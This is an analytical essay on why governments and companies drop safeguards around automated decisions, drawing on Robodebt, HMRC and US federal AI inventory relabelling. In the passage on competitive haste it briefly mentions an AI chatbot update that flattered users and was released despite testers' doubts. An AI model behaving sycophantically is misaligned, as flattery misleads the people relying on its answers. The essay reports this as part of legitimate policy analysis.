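The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% of the debts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing. Staff had previously used averaging only rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. Robodebt used averaging without those precautions, yet the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in 2015 stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

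People who disputed a debt had to find the evidence against it themselves. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so by the end of 2016 someone might have needed six-year-old payslips. The letters did not explain how the department had arrived at the debt, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*.

Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that recipients were not responsible for producing payslips to avoid a debt, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). He gave the first of five such decisions on 8 March 2017. The tribunal rejected averaging in at least 424 cases, according to the minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. It accepted averaging in another 114, but The Canberra Times'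 *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the commission found those decisions had not considered the relevant law.

The department neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor followed them, although Carney said it normally appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. A ruling could help the person who had appealed, while the software kept averaging everyone else's income. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator.

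*Accountability and justice*, which made the case for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The scheme was meant to save money, but in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister quoted the commission's estimate that the government spent A$971 million running, suspending and winding back the scheme, and that the net cost was about A$565 million.

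### Saving money

If cost is a cause, we would expect organisations to drop checks when under pressure to save money, and Robodebt fits this well. The Attorney-General's Department summarises the commission's view that officials worked under "a powerful drive for savings", and that a perceived need to "just get it done" silenced concerns about an immature proposal. In January 2015 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, objected on legal grounds. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from the minister's briefing, but still intended to use it.

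HMRC is a second example. It dropped its early payroll check because it lacked experienced staff, so skills mattered as well as cost. Robodebt also had a political cause. The minister at the time presented himself as a "welfare cop", and politicians gave the impression that benefit fraud was common, although the evidence before the commission was that it was minuscule. A government that distrusts claimants may see little need for an appeal, regardless of cost.

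Dropping a check can look like a saving even when it costs more than it saves. Suppose Ruth's office spends 100 hours a month checking flags, at £20 an hour, and a manager proposes to stop. The office saves £2,000. If 20 more households wrongly lose their payments and all of them appeal, at three hours an appeal, the office spends £1,200 on appeals. If only five appeal, it spends £300. The households lose perhaps £150 each in late fees and time off work, or £3,000 in total, but the office doesn't pay for that. The total cost exceeds £2,000 in both cases, yet the manager can truthfully report a saving of £800 if all 20 households appeal, and £1,700 if only five do.

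Robodebt's managers could not keep the savings even in their own budget, because the online part of the scheme failed and the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

Some evidence for the cost explanation is weaker than it sounds. The US Department of Energy wrote in its inventory that it uses an AI tool for emergency reports "in place of a large team" (FedScoop, 2026). But that team would have written and developed software, so the quotation doesn't show that anybody stopped reviewing the tool's output.

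Cost also can't explain why organisations lack the cheap mechanisms. Naming a person who may stop a system takes one email, and logging a version number takes a line of code. If cost were the only obstacle, nearly every organisation should have both, but many of the people ISACA polled didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

### Systems bought from a supplier

A deployer that buys a model usually depends on the supplier to fix it, and the supplier has other customers and its own priorities. If this explanation is right, organisations should find it easier to correct systems they build themselves than systems they buy.

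Bought systems are common. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed federal uses whose entries state who developed them. Only about 1,600 of the roughly 3,600 entries state this. If deployed uses do so about as often as the rest, the share for all deployed uses could be anywhere from 32% to 88%. Among uses that agencies hadn't yet deployed, contracting and in-house development were about equally common. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building more themselves, or that they can build a prototype but need a supplier to put it into service. In the second case, the people who understood the prototype may not be the ones who maintain the final system.

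None of this shows that bought systems have fewer safeguards. The federal inventory collects answers on both development and safeguards, so someone could check, but gaps in both sets of answers would make the result uncertain. Reliance on a supplier also doesn't explain every failure. The AI companies that released faulty updates to their own chatbots had no supplier to wait for, and Robodebt's managers didn't need a supplier's permission to stop averaging incomes.

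Robodebt shows that responsibility can be divided within a government. Social Services understood the law and Human Services ran the payments, but officials at Human Services were reluctant to share information about the proposal. Social Services had legal advice in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. The commission concluded that a senior Social Services official later avoided asking too closely how the scheme would work without averaging, partly because the minister wanted it to go ahead. It recommended that the two departments' agreement require them to disclose legal advice on shared work to each other. A council and its software supplier could use a similar clause to require disclosure of known faults.

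### Labels that remove the duty

US federal agencies must follow the minimum practices only for high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. An official can therefore free a use from all of these practices by determining in writing that it doesn't meet that definition. Agencies did this for 110 uses, far more often than they disclosed waivers.

If officials use labels to avoid work, relabelling should increase around deadlines and be more common for systems whose safeguards aren't ready. There is some evidence of the increase around deadlines.

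#### The relabelling of April 2026

Around the deadline of 3 April 2026, the Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact, according to FedScoop. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI system for managing records. All three were then exempt from the required practices.

The Energy Department didn't answer FedScoop's questions. The EPA said it was using routine verification and continued risk monitoring to confirm the status of its existing AI uses and apply the necessary oversight. It didn't explain why this system's label changed.

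The new labels may still be correct. One of Energy's two uses was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant for office work such as email and documents. If staff use it to tidy meeting notes, nobody needs a right of appeal. The other, Copilot Studio, is harder to judge because staff can use it to build their own assistants. The label should depend on what they build, since an assistant that ranks job applicants affects people's rights and one that finds the canteen menu doesn't. A records system is usually harmless too, unless a missing file could change the outcome of someone's case.

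The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because a deadline gives officials a reason to avoid work but also makes them read entries they may have filled in carelessly months before.

#### Changes between 2024 and 2025

Brookings compared the labels in the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Among the uses it could match, agencies kept the high-risk label on 175, or 85%, of those that had one. They downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. Eight other uses gained the label. The definition had narrowed from uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to those whose output is the "principal basis" for a decision, so some downgrades may reflect only the rule change. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the output didn't meet the "principal basis" test.

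These numbers aren't evidence of a general rush to remove labels. But Brookings could match only about 207 of the 351 uses that agencies had labelled as risky in 2024, partly because agencies rename uses or leave out their identification numbers. The number of downgrades among the other 144 or so is unknown.

Agencies also interpret the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled a use as not high-impact whenever the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept the high-impact label on similar uses while noting that the output wasn't the *sole* basis. Its reading seems closer to the memorandum, which refers to "a" principal basis and so allows more than one.

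Two Department of Justice offices listed what appears to be the same tool under different labels. The tool, PATTERN, predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, and officials have used its results to help decide who is eligible for early release. Unless the two offices use it for different purposes, one of the labels is wrong.

#### The health department's reasons

The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that none of the four uses the department had treated as risky a year earlier still had a high-risk label, though one may have been removed from the list or renamed.

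One of them extracts information about the parents of children border officials have separated from their families. The department said it changed the label because the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and isn't a principal basis for decisions. That may well be true, but if the tool misses a parent's name, the official who makes the decision may never look for that parent. A system can supply the facts without recommending anything, as the payroll data did in Ruth's case.

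Another use involved reports about the safety of children who had left the agency's care. In 2024 the tool was also meant to recommend which reports staff should read first. A similar 2025 entry lists only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. Lowering the risk label was reasonable if the department really removed the ranking. But if it only deleted the sentence about ranking from the entry, an untested ranking could still put a report about a child in danger last. The department did not respond to FedScoop, and Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT pointed out that the published justifications are only two sentences long.

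#### The personnel office's guidance

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained how it would apply the test to recruitment. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Scott Kupor (2026), writes that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The official's own review is then the justification for the decision.

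The guidance doesn't let an agency escape the duties by adding a signature. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal". If officials in practice approve the output without looking at the underlying record, the use is high-impact whatever the procedure claims. The same applies if the official's written reasons for rejecting an applicant merely repeat the AI's. The table in the guidance gives examples:

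| Use | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a job advertisement | An official checks and revises the draft | An official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
| Screening résumés against minimum qualifications | An official reads the application and bases the decision on it | Officials approve the AI's answer without independent review |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the candidate's answers | Nobody can trace the scores |
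| Analysing past recruitment as a whole | No decision about an individual depends on it | Not applicable, but using the results to judge a person needs a new assessment |

Applied to Ruth's case, the same reasoning would make the model high-impact, because the caseworker confirmed a label without opening the payroll entries.

Real review uses up much of the time that the software saves. Suppose 300 people apply for a job. Reading the applications takes 75 hours at 15 minutes each, and reading only AI summaries takes ten hours at two minutes each. An official who reads only the summaries saves 65 hours but hasn't reviewed the record, so the agency owes applicants the full safeguards. If the summary linked each claim to the right page of the application, a proper check might take six minutes, or 30 hours in total. This could still save more than half the time, but a busy manager would have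 to resist saving another 20 hours by having officials read only the summaries.

Kupor also encourages agencies to adopt AI and writes that they "should not wait" for OPM's own tools. An agency that decides a use isn't high-impact must document the decision, keep its hiring records auditable, and leave open the existing ways to challenge a rejection. But the guidance creates no new right of appeal, and OPM describes it as its own view, not an official determination by the White House budget office.

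#### When a new label is correct

An agency should be able to say which fact justifies the new label. Perhaps the first label was a mistake, as it may have been for an office assistant, or the agency has since removed the system's influence on decisions. Having a person now sign the result isn't enough. Kupor's model form provides for the agency to reconsider its determination if the workflow changes or an audit finds that the review isn't working as described. Outsiders could check the justification if the agency published the old label, the new label and the reason side by side, which would take little extra work.

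Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would leave officials less room for interpretation, but they would have to complete all the safeguards for more tools that hardly matter.

### Missing records and ignored warnings

Without a log, nobody can reconstruct a decision. Suppose Ruth's office corrects the duplicate payroll entry by overwriting it and keeps no copy of the original. When an auditor reruns the model on the corrected record, Ruth's claim scores 0.15, so the caseworker appears to have suspended her for no reason and the maintainer can't find a fault.

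There is good evidence of poor record-keeping. Veterans Affairs couldn't tell which medical notes staff had written with AI, and the IRS couldn't prove that it had tested its data. Nobody took minutes at the early meetings about Robodebt in October 2014. But a missing log is as much a part of the problem as a cause of it, because it explains why a correction fails but not why nobody kept a log.

Weak feedback is a more convincing cause in theory, because managers who wrongly assume that few appeals mean few errors have no reason to spend money on improvements. If weak feedback were the main cause, we would expect managers who received clear evidence of errors to have acted on it.

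Robodebt's managers mostly had access to evidence of its problems, including the tribunal rulings, the results of the 2014 comparison and complaints in the press. The government also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme, but never took delivery of its critical report. The manager of the department's appeals branch hadn't read the key ruling against averaging, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She told the commission that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

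That works out at about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work and didn't all need to read every decision, but one person could have listed those about averaging. Even a good record of why appeals succeed only helps if somebody has to respond to it. The commission recommended that the departments set up a system to identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level decisions, which would help other claimants use them.

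### Skills, haste and enforcement

US agencies regularly report that they lack people who understand AI. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reports that agencies also cited poor data, outdated computer systems and tight budgets in their 2025 compliance plans. Several had given nearly identical answers a year earlier. Brookings counted about 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% of them mentioned AI. Job cuts in 2025 may have removed some of the specialists agencies had recently hired.

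However, the agencies were mostly describing obstacles to using AI, not to correcting it. Testing a new model version takes technical skill, but anyone who can read a payslip and has the authority to restore Ruth's payment could hear her appeal. A skills shortage should therefore lead to poor change management more often than to missing appeals, but the federal inventory doesn't cover change management, so nobody can use it to check this.

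Rushed deployments are easy to find, but it is harder to show that competition causes the rush. The commission was struck by how rushed Robodebt's implementation had been, but Human Services had no competitor in collecting the debts. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and gave reasons other than competition, including good test results. Competition probably does make an AI company less willing to delay a release. Proving it would take internal documents, such as a record of a decision to skip a test because a competitor was about to launch.

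There is better evidence on enforcement. If weak enforcement is a cause, we would expect organisations to act when a requirement has consequences and put it off when it doesn't. Federal agencies had known about broadly similar requirements since March 2024, yet Veterans Affairs withdrew some systems and Labor paused or ended others around the deadline two years later. Homeland Security published its update more than three months late with no visible penalty. Compliance plans were due in September 2025, but FedScoop could find neither a plan nor a strategy from nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. A government shutdown may explain some of the gaps.

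In Australia, the royal commission into Robodebt found that several bodies that could have challenged the scheme, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office, were ineffective at hindering it. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, some only in principle. One recommendation was to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review. In March 2026, member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for such a law in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). She was responding to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people the royal commission had referred.

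Australia's employment department kept unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments until July 2024, a year after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported. Officials didn't quickly check whether another system followed the law, even after a national scandal about automated benefit decisions. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

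### When an organisation can reasonably do without

Many AI uses affect nobody's rights, and giving every use the same safeguards would be wasteful. Most of NASA's systems, for example, are still in research, according to FedScoop. NASA told the site that it had assessed three potentially high-impact uses and decided that none met the definition.

Suppose an agency has 400 uses of AI, ten of which affect decisions about people, and the full set of safeguards takes 40 hours for each use. Covering all 400 takes 16,000 hours, and covering only the ten takes 400. Staff could use the 15,600-hour difference to review 20,800 appeals at 45 minutes each. An agency that labels every use high-impact may therefore protect people less than one that chooses carefully which uses to label.

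Review also delays decisions, including correct ones that people are waiting for. An Australian Senate committee's chapter, *Automated decision-making*, lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits of automation. A mandatory check on every case could reduce all three, especially if reviewers overturn too many correct results. For a decision that is easy to reverse, a prompt appeal may be enough.

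These arguments justify lighter safeguards for minor uses, or an appeal instead of a check before the decision. They don't excuse a deployer that stops somebody's income and has no record of why. Robodebt's managers couldn't have claimed that review would make their results less accurate, because the manual calculations had already shown how unreliable averaging was.

### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the causes by how directly the evidence links them to a missing or ineffective mechanism, so a cause near the bottom may still matter a great deal. Savings come first because official investigations in two countries linked them to the loss of a particular check.

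| Rank | Cause | What the evidence documents | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressure to save money | Robodebt's managers pushed ahead in pursuit of savings; HMRC dropped a check partly for lack of staff | That cost also explains ordinary deployments, including those without the cheap mechanisms |
| 2 | Weak enforcement | Oversight bodies failed to stop Robodebt; some US agencies acted at the deadline and others missed it without a visible penalty | That stronger penalties would have made the rest comply |
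| 3 | Classification | A new label removes the duties, and agencies apply the test inconsistently | That officials choose labels to avoid the work |
| 4 | Weak or ignored feedback | Robodebt's managers didn't act on tribunal rulings | That managers elsewhere mistake few appeals for few errors |
| 5 | Missing records | Several agencies couldn't reconstruct or prove what they had done | That poor records are a cause and not just another symptom |
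| 6 | Competitive haste | Officials rushed Robodebt, and OpenAI released an update despite warnings | That competition caused the haste |
| 7 | Lack of skills | Agencies report shortages of AI specialists | That the shortages prevent appeals, overrides or careful changes |
| 8 | Split responsibility with a supplier | Contractors have a part in 72% of deployed federal uses with a stated origin | That bought systems have fewer safeguards than those built in-house |
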